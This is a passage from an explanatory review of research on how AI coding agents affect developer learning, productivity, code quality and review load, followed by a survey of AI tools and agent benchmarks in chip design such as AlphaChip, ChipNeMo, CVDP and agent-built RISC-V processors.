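Shen and Tamkin suspected that agents would harm learning more than chat does, because agents require less thought from the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a related question, whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned half the students an agent that edited their files, and the other half a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short explanations or general examples of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

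Students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time than students with the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference researchers usually consider large. Among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on an initial test of web programming also built better websites. Nearly everyone with the agent built a good website, so the result no longer indicated who knew the subject. Most students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent.

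All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own website, using only the limited chatbot. Those who had started with the agent did slightly better, if anything. Balepur and colleagues argue that this was only because these students started from better code. Among students whose first websites were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

That comparison is less reliable than the rest of the experiment because students with equally good websites may differ in skill. A student who built a perfect website with the limited chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than one who did so with the agent. The researchers adjusted for the initial test, but a test of twelve multiple-choice questions measures skill imperfectly. The experiment shows that the agent reduced understanding, but it does not clearly show that this made the code harder for students to extend.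 It also compared two kinds of AI rather than AI use with no AI use.

### What randomization has settled, and why it is getting harder

The trials rule out a single speedup for all programming with AI. The lower end of the interval in the web-server experiment was a speedup of at least 1.3, while the whole interval in METR's first trial was below 1, which means a slowdown. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the two trials differed in their participants, tasks, tools and year, so they cannot show which of these mattered most. The trials also show that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed, and that using AI to finish a task can leave people with a weaker understanding of it.

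Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used only five of them, so the results of two studies are often hard to compare. Wittig and Mailach conclude that assistants can support productivity but that the effect depends on the context.

Much of the experimental evidence is also old. In May 2026, METR noted that most relevant experiments other than its own two dated from 2024 or earlier. None of the trials described here measured how much the agents of late 2026 speed up professional developers. METR does not seem to have published results from a redesigned trial.

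Such a trial would be expensive, and more expensive as AI improves. If a task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, then at $50 an hour the researchers must pay $1,000 for the work done by hand and $100 for the work done with AI. They also have to make sure that participants follow the rules. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly because they expected students to break a complete ban.

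METR has considered several new designs. If researchers set the tasks, developers couldn't hold back the ones where AI helps most, but the work would be less realistic. Having each developer do either all or none of their work with AI would also reduce the withholding of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Bowley doubts that a good controlled experiment is practical now that nearly everyone uses these tools.

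*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day experiment at a robotics company. Each day, one group worked without AI in the morning and with an agent in the afternoon, while the other group did the reverse. Each engineer did every type of task with and without AI, but never repeated a task. Engineers may tolerate half a day without AI more easily than weeks without it, and comparing each engineer's work under both conditions reduces the effect of differences in skill. But the team lead had to set tasks short enough to fit into the day, so a design like this cannot measure how agents affect a project over several months.

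## Output and code quality in firms and open-source projects

Most experiments measure single tasks, so they can't show whether faster coding leads to more finished software, or whether AI-written code causes problems months later. Company records and open-source projects can help answer both questions, because researchers can follow the same people and code for years. But these developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, rather than being assigned it at random, and other things in their work may have changed at the same time.

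### Comparing developers with their own past

Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before she started using AI and 30 afterwards. If colleagues whose use of AI did not change went from 20 to 24 over the same months, some of her increase would probably have happened anyway. Dividing her growth by theirs (1.5/1.2) gives an estimated gain from AI of 25%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if her output would have grown at the same rate as theirs had she not started using AI.

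Comparing AI users with non-users is less reliable than comparing each developer with their own past, because early adopters are often unusual. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters had opened far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI. Comparing developers with their own past removes lasting differences such as skill, but changes that coincide with adoption can still distort the result. For example, developers tend to try new tools during busy periods.

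To estimate the bias in their analysis of AI tools, Demirer and colleagues ran it on two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, became much more active for a few weeks and then returned to normal. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs the same way on any machine, settled at 23% more commits. Because Docker may itself help developers, the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. The effects they found for coding agents were several times larger.

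Misidentifying AI users can also distort results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's engineers, notes that earlier studies that identified AI users from traces such as instruction files and co-author lines reported anything from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests, and that some found large gains that faded after a few months.

Management targets can also distort pull request counts. Developers can meet a target by splitting each change in two or working at weekends, which raises the count even if AI has not made them more productive.

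### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company studied by He and colleagues told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without usage limits. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

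AI probably caused much of this increase, but the data cannot show how much. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.46. Starting to use AI added about 12%, and the rest came as people used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive developers also have more reason to use AI heavily.

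The rest of the doubling reached all developers at once in early 2026. Better models, AI reviewers or changes unrelated to AI could have caused it, so He and colleagues place the total effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure depends on the method. Their preferred model puts the average effect of adoption at 22%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI put it at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. By 2026 few non-adopters were left to compare with. About a third of the supposed non-users had also opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

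The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and output barely changed when the order was announced. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine upkeep. However, the number of files per pull request stayed the same, so some of the extra lines may be wordier code. None of these checks measures the work's value to customers.

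Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers on large, mature projects. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference.

### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They used Microsoft's records of Copilot use and public traces of Claude Code and Codex to determine when developers adopted the tools. They took their comparison group from a year earlier because a person who seemed to avoid AI in 2025 might have used it privately. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation was over.

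For all generations of tools together, the 180% rise in commits shrank to 50% for the number of projects a developer worked on and 30% for releases. The same decline appears within each generation:

| Measure | Code completion | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
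| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The researchers explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). With code completion, lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Applying the formula to each later stage in turn predicts 9% more releases, close to the 10% observed.

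Under this formula, even unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by only 59%, because that stage also needs human effort. The formula is a variant of the idea behind Amdahl's law. The researchers chose its two parameters to match the code-completion figures, so its close fit is not independent evidence. Agents did better than the formula predicted at several later stages, presumably because they also help with work such as opening pull requests.

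The 180% figure averages each developer's percentage change, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time engineer. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits. The agents in the table raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

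The extra software has not attracted a matching number of users. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps on Google's store and new extensions on Chrome's did not rise either. These figures don't cover software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses, which is much of what professional developers make.

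### Why the estimates differ

Company averages are much lower. According to Reock's *AI-assisted engineering*, a DX report based on more than 400 companies, pull requests rose only 10% to 15% between November 2024 and February 2026. The report recommends continuous measurement, which DX sells. DX's customers may also manage their engineers more closely than other companies do.

Part of the gap is due to timing. DX's comparison ended in February 2026, while the company that ordered a doubling reached it in April, after a steep rise that began early that year. According to DX, the average share of code written by AI rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026. A comparison ending in summer 2026 might therefore have shown a larger increase in pull requests.

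The studies also cover different developers and companies. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect on developers who chose to adopt a tool, including many with little activity. DX's average includes engineers who use AI only occasionally and companies with older code. He and colleagues studied a company with generous budgets, many new repositories and strong pressure to use AI. They regard their estimate as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

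The studies also used different measures. Demirer and colleagues' 180% figure is for commits, while DX counted pull requests, which rose less than commits even in Demirer and colleagues' study. DX's data also show why a comparison group is needed. Daily AI users merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week and non-users 1.5, but the non-users' figure had risen from 1.2 in a single quarter. Something other than their own AI use must have changed, such as who was in the group or how their teams worked.

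Older tools produced smaller effects. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. The early Copilot trials suggested the opposite, and He and colleagues found no clear difference by seniority among engineers, so it is still uncertain who benefits most.

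Researchers also disagree about whether output rises because models improve or because people learn to use them. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on Claude Code's earliest users was fairly stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that the better model was responsible. A separate study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users did not gain more than non-users after any new model appeared. Their comparison is weak because only 36 developers went even a month without AI after the last release they studied. A better model could also have helped users and non-users alike, for instance by improving the company's automatic reviewers.

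### What happens to the code after merging

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The number of pull requests that reverted earlier work increased, but more slowly than the total, so their share fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature. The two differences were almost equal, so these developers seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The company's data did not include outages or unreported defects, and many flaws take longer than a week to appear.

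Evidence from open-source projects is less favourable to AI. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, recording whether a later commit changed or removed each line, and for what purpose. The overall rate of change or removal was 11% higher for lines written by AI agents than for lines written by people, but the uncertainty interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher.

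Lines written by agents needed corrections at a 49% higher rate than lines written by humans, with an interval of 5% to 112%. The absolute difference was small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Automatic scanners also found 14% more security weaknesses per line in agents' code, and the rate of severe weaknesses was 51% higher.

These comparisons adjust for project and file type, but not for task difficulty. Agents may have worked on newer features that would have needed more fixes whoever wrote them. Agents may also label their bug fixes more clearly. At He and colleagues' company, 78% of AI-labelled pull requests had a title that revealed their type, compared with 63% of the others. Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' lines, so clearer labels could account for some of the gap, although Xia and Miller used a language model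 to classify unclear commits. But some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no trace, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

Besides bugs, poor code can create technical debt, the extra work that a quick or clumsy solution leaves for whoever changes the code later. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, in which warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%. The projects sped up at first, but the gain faded while the extra warnings and complexity remained. A similar study of coding agents found that the same two measures rose by about 18% and 39%.

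In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers extended code that others had written with AI and found it no harder to maintain. There could still be a maintenance penalty, because such an experiment would miss complexity that builds up over hundreds of changes. *A Few Pages of Markdown* reports that some controlled studies have also found no significant increase in security flaws.

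The results vary between companies too. Reock reports that some of DX's customers saw quality improve as AI use grew, while at others the share of changes that caused a failure rose by almost two percentage points. DX's benchmark for that share is 4%, so a rise of this size would increase it by about half. DORA's surveys also linked AI use to less stable software.

AI may save some developers time while adding maintenance work for others. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) argues that AI adds to the burden on an open-source project's core contributors, who review other people's code and fit it into the project. AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards, and core contributors did a disproportionate share of it. Xia and Miller found that when the share of a project's code written by agents was ten percentage points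 higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction were about 9% higher.

### Review as the bottleneck

At the company with the doubling target, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
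|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. These figures don't prove that reviewers became careless, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But reviewers had less time for each change, and nearly a third of changes had no human review.

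Among merged pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more changes were merged without written comments.

Skipping review may lead to more rework of agents' code. In Xia and Miller's data, each ten-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more later changes to agents' code, relative to human code. But together, the six project characteristics they tested, including this one, explained only 6% of the differences between projects. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, which could account for some of the association.

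Open-source projects have seen similar growth. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two popular projects for running language models. vLLM merged an average of 38 pull requests a month from February to September 2023 and 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. Comments per pull request rose from 0.87 to 3.63, although the typical change did not get larger. Half of the changes in the latest period merged within about a day, but one in ten took more than 16 days.

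Not all of this growth can be due to AI, because both projects also became far more popular and gained ten or eleven contributors a month. But Li and colleagues are wrong to call the growth overwhelmingly human-driven on the grounds that automated accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the pull requests. Their study would count an agent's work as human if a developer submitted it from a personal account.

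### One change from prompt to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers choose a delivery date. The hours below are invented, but the 20% increase in review time comes from He and colleagues.

| Stage | Hours by hand | Hours with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on what the change should do | 4 | 4 |
| Write the code and its tests | 8 | 2 |
| Wait for review and answer comments | 20 | 24 |
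| Test with other systems and get approvals | 30 | 30 |
| Wait for the next release | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 78 |

A developer who has an agent write and test a checkout-page feature might check the result and open a pull request after two hours instead of eight, but the request may then wait longer for review. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-labelled ones waited about 15% longer for their first human review and then took about 20% longer to merge. They did not go through more rounds of review, so the delay probably came from reviewers' limited time rather than extra rework.

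After merging the code, the team still has to check that the warehouse can deliver on the chosen date and that customers with disabilities can use the new menu. Another team may own the warehouse software and have its own schedule. Customers get the feature only two hours sooner, even though the agent made writing the code four times as fast.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, who used four AI agents to build five features for a digital signature service. He finished the project in nine weeks, whereas the bank had planned for four people to take eighteen. His output per hour, measured in the bank's own complexity points, rose more than fivefold between the first three weeks and the last three. But the average lead time for a piece of work was 15 days at the start and 18 at the end, because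 work still had to wait for acceptance testing, accessibility approval and other teams.

The fivefold rise overstates the gain because the engineer spent the first weeks on preparation that earned few points, and later work included more of the tasks that the bank's scoring system favours. The case also involves only one engineer, who helped run the study. But it shows how output can rise without lead times falling. In the shop example, the developer can start her next feature six hours earlier, so she may finish more features in a month even though each one takes almost as long to reach customers.

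Companies are trying to shorten the later stages too. According to DX, Dropbox has agents rate the risk of each change to help developers and reviewers decide how to handle it. This could reduce the 24 hours of review in the example, but the shop would still spend 52 hours on planning, wider testing, approvals and waiting for a release. Reock likewise finds that developers lose more time to meetings and waiting for automated checks than they save with AI.

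## Chip design tools in tests and in company use

Chip companies use two very different kinds of AI tool. Optimizers search through possible layouts or tool settings for one that does well on measures such as wire length, speed and power use. Language-model assistants write RTL, tests, scripts and assertions (statements that must always hold, such as "this buffer never overflows"), or help engineers work out why a simulation failed. Software can score every layout an optimizer tries, so people mostly argue about whether another method would have found a better one. The difficulty with an assistant's code is finding out whether it is correct. A few systems, such as Google's AlphaEvolve, combine the two approaches by searching over programs that a language model writes.

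### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip is an optimizer that plans the layout of a block, which is one part of a chip. A block contains macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memories, and often millions of much smaller logic gates. The positions of the macros strongly affect how long the wires are and how fast the block can run. Even with only 1,000 possible positions, a hundred macros could be arranged in nearly 10³⁰⁰ ways, so no program can try them all. Engineers often spent weeks placing macros by hand.

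AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that receives a description of the parts and their connections, and places one macro at a time on a grid. Conventional software then places the small gates and estimates the total wire length and the congestion, meaning how crowded the wires are. Shortening the wires can increase congestion. If two memories that exchange thousands of signals sit side by side, the wires between them are short but must all fit into a narrow gap. The reward is higher when both estimates are lower, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Google first trains the network on other blocks, so it is already partly trained when it starts a new one. In *Nature* in 2021, Google researchers reported that the method took less than six hours to produce layouts comparable to or better than those of human experts.

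Google has used AlphaChip in designing several generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs its AI models. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who all helped develop AlphaChip, write in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the method is used to design chips across Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that outside chipmakers have extended it.

A team at the University of California, San Diego tested the code Google had published and reported in 2023 that a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing usually did better. Simulated annealing is a search method from the 1980s that moves parts at random and keeps the changes that improve the score. It also accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with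 weak alternatives instead of the best commercial software. Critics also said that nobody outside Google could reproduce the main results, because they came from TPU blocks that the company had not released.

Goldie and colleagues reply that the 2023 study did not run the method as the *Nature* paper described it. They say it skipped the training on earlier blocks, used one-twentieth as many processes to try out layouts and half as many GPUs, stopped before the network had finished learning, and used test cases unlike modern chips. The missing training is probably the most serious of these faults, because AlphaChip's advantage over a search that starts afresh each time should come from learning from earlier blocks. *Nature* investigated the complaints about the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum, in 2024.

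If Google's account is right, the 2023 study did not fairly test the full method, but that doesn't show that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned rival. Google's continued use suggests that its engineers find the tool useful, though simulated annealing might have given them similar layouts with the same computing power. To settle whether AlphaChip is better, someone would have to run a fully trained version and the best alternatives on the same modern blocks, with equal time and computing power, and compare the finished layouts rather than early estimates.

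Synopsys's DSO.ai (2020) and Cadence's Cerebrus (2021) are commercial optimizers that search for good settings for synthesis and layout software, which engineers otherwise tune by trial and error. If a vendor reports that its optimizer cut a chip's power use by a tenth, the figure means little unless customers know how well engineers had already tuned the settings.

### ChipNeMo, an assistant trained on private documents

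*ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what a language model can learn from a chip company's archive. The Nvidia team started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and continued its training on the company's RTL, testbenches, specifications and other documents. For the largest version this took 20,500 hours of GPU time, about 1% of what Meta had used for the original. The team then trained the model to follow instructions, using about 1,400 examples from chip design and many more general conversations. The order mattered, because when the team started from a version that Meta had already prepared for chat, the result was useless for chip design tasks.

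For questions about Nvidia's designs, they also added retrieval. A search program finds relevant passages in internal documents and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. They tested the largest version on three uses:

| Use | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering engineers' questions | 88 questions, with answers rated from 1 to 7 | 6.0, higher than GPT-4 |
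| Writing scripts for design tools | Short tasks that a program checked, and 50 harder ones that engineers rated | More than 70% of simple scripts correct, better than GPT-4 |
| Summarising bug reports and suggesting who should fix the bug | 30 long reports, with output rated from 1 to 7 | Above 5, but lower than GPT-4 |

The private training helped most where public data didn't help. GPT-4 solved almost none of the short tasks for an in-house Python tool because it had not been trained on the tool's commands. Summarising a bug report, by contrast, takes less specialised knowledge. The 70% figure is generous, since it seems to count a task as solved if any of five attempts was correct.

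Nvidia rated ChipNeMo's output but did not measure whether it saved engineers time. A good answer might save an engineer an afternoon, or only the minute it would take to ask a colleague. The comparison with GPT-4 is also out of date. Current agents can read an in-house manual while they work, which may give them much of what ChipNeMo had to learn in training.

### How tests score generated RTL

*ChipNeMo* did not test whether the model could write working circuits. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 156 exercises from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. The exercises range from simple logic to state machines, such as a circuit that steps a traffic light through its colours. A program simulates a model's circuit and a correct solution, then compares their outputs. According to *From English to ASIC* (2024), the model makes 20 attempts at each exercise.

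The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model writes 10 circuits for one problem and 3 of them work. Pass@1 is the chance that a circuit picked at random works, which is 30%. There are 252 ways to pick 5 of the 10 circuits, and 21 of those contain only faulty circuits, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. In general, if c of n attempts are correct, pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

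If three of ten generated circuits work, the score is 30% when one circuit is picked at random and 92% when five are picked and at least one has to work. The higher score is useful only to a team that can tell which of the five works. A benchmark has a test for this, but an engineer with five versions of a new block would have to verify them, which is often the slowest part of the job.

VerilogEval soon became too easy. In *Revisiting VerilogEval*, Pinckney, Batten and Liu (2024) found that GPT-4o passed 63% of the benchmark's tasks when writing a circuit from a specification, and agents reached up to 94% on benchmarks of this kind. Nvidia's researchers therefore made a harder benchmark, CVDP, described in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025). About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 passed quality checks. The problems include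 writing RTL from a specification, changing existing code, fixing bugs, writing tests and answering questions. For most coding problems, a hidden program tests the model's code in simulation, so the model cannot fit its answer to the test.

The best model in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@1 of 34% on the coding problems. It fixed 53% of the bugs but solved only 6% of the problems that involved writing a checker, the part of a testbench that decides whether the outputs are right. Models often failed even to write valid testbench code. This was a serious weakness because verification takes about half the time in a typical chip project.

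By March 2026 the best result had risen to 58.6%, scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026). However, this figure and the earlier one probably cover different problems. All the 2026 percentages are consistent with a set of 302 problems. CVDP has 305 single-answer problems about writing or repairing RTL, and another 189 about tests and assertions, which need a commercial simulator to score. The 2026 test therefore seems to have left out tests and assertions, where models had done worst. On the 305 RTL problems alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about 43% in 2025, so the real improvement was closer to 15 percentage points than 25.

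Yubeaton and colleagues also tried CVDP's agent problems, which include harder tasks, with and without tools for compiling and simulating the code:

| Model | Pass@1 without tools | Pass@1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 42.0% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% |

The tools should have helped the models, but the models also had to find the files and edit them through typed commands, and 39% of Kimi's runs crashed. Gemini's score recovered to 47.6% when its instructions required it to read every file, plan its changes and check them before finishing. Gemini had simulated its circuit in 27% of its successful runs and 8% of its failed ones. Simulation may have helped it catch mistakes, or may have been easier to run on the simpler problems.

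### Errors hidden in stored data

The best evidence on newer agents comes from much larger tasks. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had four agents build circuits that run small language models such as Llama 3.2. The researchers' reference designs have between about 7,000 and 32,000 lines of RTL. An agent might get 12 hours and 420 tool calls for one attempt, and one full round of tests and synthesis takes 162 minutes on one of the designs.

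These circuits are hard to test because they store data that later steps use. For example, a faulty circuit may save a result before the next part of the chip has accepted it. If that part is briefly busy, the circuit saves the result again and leaves an extra entry in memory. Wang and colleagues built a small example with this fault. The stored data was wrong from step 2, but the circuit did not choose a wrong word until step 6, so a test that compared only the first five words would have missed the fault.

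The agents could run a set of public tests as they worked. Wang and colleagues then froze each design and ran hidden tests with new inputs, resets and memory delays. In 148 cases, a design passed every public test but failed the hidden tests. The hidden tests also missed faults. When the researchers retested 69 accepted designs under further conditions, 45 failed, even though the new tests were no longer than the old ones.

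OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored highest overall, at about 25 out of 100. The score is an agent's success rate at building a correct circuit multiplied by its success rate at making a correct circuit faster, so an agent that succeeded half the time at both would score 25. More than a third of the attempts to speed up a correct circuit failed to produce a correct one.

In one comparison of feedback, some agents were told only that an output was wrong, while others were also told which stored value had gone wrong first. The extra information raised the acceptance rate by 25 to 47 percentage points for every combination of agent and task, and cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5. To provide this information, a team needs a reference program that gives the correct stored values at every step. Many chip projects have some kind of reference model, but writing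 one this detailed is a large job.

### A processor from a 219-word specification

Some agents have designed whole processors. The startup Verkor reported that its agent system turned a 219-word description of a simple processor into a finished layout in 12 hours without human help. The processor, called VerCore in *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), runs programs for RISC-V, a processor standard that any company may use.

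The system wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote RTL and a testbench for each part, then combined the parts. To test the whole processor, it ran programs on both VerCore and Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and compared the results. In one test, VerCore executed an instruction that a jump should have skipped, which put a wrong value in a register. The system compared the records of the two runs, traced the error to the logic that discards skipped instructions, and worked out a fix. Once the tests passed, the system used reports from the layout software to make the design faster.

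People still specified a five-stage design that starts one instruction at a time, supplied Spike as a reference, and set a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Without that limit, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. It also sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software. In one case it reasoned that fewer lines of dependent code would make the circuit faster, although the delay depends on the gates and wires the code describes. Krishna and colleagues conclude that such systems still need guidance from experienced chip architects.

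Verkor simulated VerCore and laid it out, but nobody has manufactured it, as the journalist Luke James pointed out in Tom's Hardware. The layout software estimated a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, below the target of 1.6 GHz. The layout used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no foundry offers, so Verkor would have to redo the physical design before a foundry could make the chip.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo processor that has run on real hardware. Agents developed it from a very simple processor into one that can handle three instructions at once and run them out of order. People set the goals, suggested the main directions and approved the work, and the agents wrote the RTL. The records for three of the changes contain 11 messages from people, 29 candidate designs and 115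 simulations.

The processor runs on an FPGA board. On CoreMark, a standard small benchmark, its speed per megahertz was 12% higher than the best published figure among the open-source designs that Itoh and Kadomoto listed. But it used more than twice as many of the FPGA's logic elements as that design and ran at a lower clock speed. A full CoreMark test on the FPGA took 24.5 minutes, including the time to put the design on the board, compared with 3.9 hours in simulation. The difference matters because slow simulation limits how often an agent can try again.

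Other announcements rest on company claims. Architect Labs says that two people wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator, and that its system then designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA. Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) reports that another startup's agents designed a processor called Frostbite, which the company says does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core. That figure comes from tests before manufacture. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. On the other 15, Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per watt, which is a better guide to its efficiency on new software.

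At least one person has gone further and submitted an agent-built design for manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how this person directed a group of agents in evenings and weekends for five weeks, then sent the design to a shared manufacturing run, which splits the cost among many small designs. The paper covers the work up to submission and does not report a working chip.

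### Why passing the tests is not enough for manufacture

A testbench can try only a tiny share of what a circuit might have to do. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that Verkor's next system built a unit that adds or subtracts two 32-bit numbers and checked it with 918,000 test cases. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of such numbers, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. Good tests concentrate on the cases most likely to fail, and formal verification can sometimes cover every input to a small unit, but neither can cover everything a large chip might do over months of use.

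Simulations of a whole design are also often too short. The same system spent 80 hours on VerTQ, an accelerator that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory. Verkor had few simulation servers, so it could test the complete design only with a text of 64 tokens instead of the 32,000 it wanted. The test could easily have missed faults that appear only when the memory is nearly full.

Itoh and Kadomoto found a fault that a testbench would have missed if it checked only whether the answers were right. A change to their processor made a ten-round trial run faster. In a longer run, the modified processor was 2.6% faster until round 238, when it got stuck in a slower state and then needed about 10% more clock cycles. One of its predictors had started making certain instructions wait unnecessarily, and nothing corrected it.

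The tests may also contain the same mistakes as the design. If an agent misreads the specification and then writes both the RTL and the testbench from that misreading, the design will pass its tests despite the error. An independent reference such as Spike reduces this risk, but a new kind of chip may not have one.

Functionally correct RTL is not necessarily ready to manufacture. The layout must meet the foundry's rules, and the chip must run at full speed in hot and cold conditions without using too much power. Engineers must also check that the chip works with its firmware and that the factory can test each copy. VerilogEval and CVDP scores cover almost none of this. Since a respin can cost tens of millions of dollars, a team will want strong evidence on each point before it approves the design.

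### What companies sell and claim

The large design-software companies now sell agents, or plan to. In September 2026 Synopsys announced Autopilot, which has seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. According to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026), the company planned to make the platform generally available by the end of the year. Siemens (2026) has announced agents that work for long periods and use its established design software to check each decision, rather than checking only at the end. This is a sensible way to deal with errors that stay hidden for many steps, but Siemens's description of its own product does not show how well the checks work.

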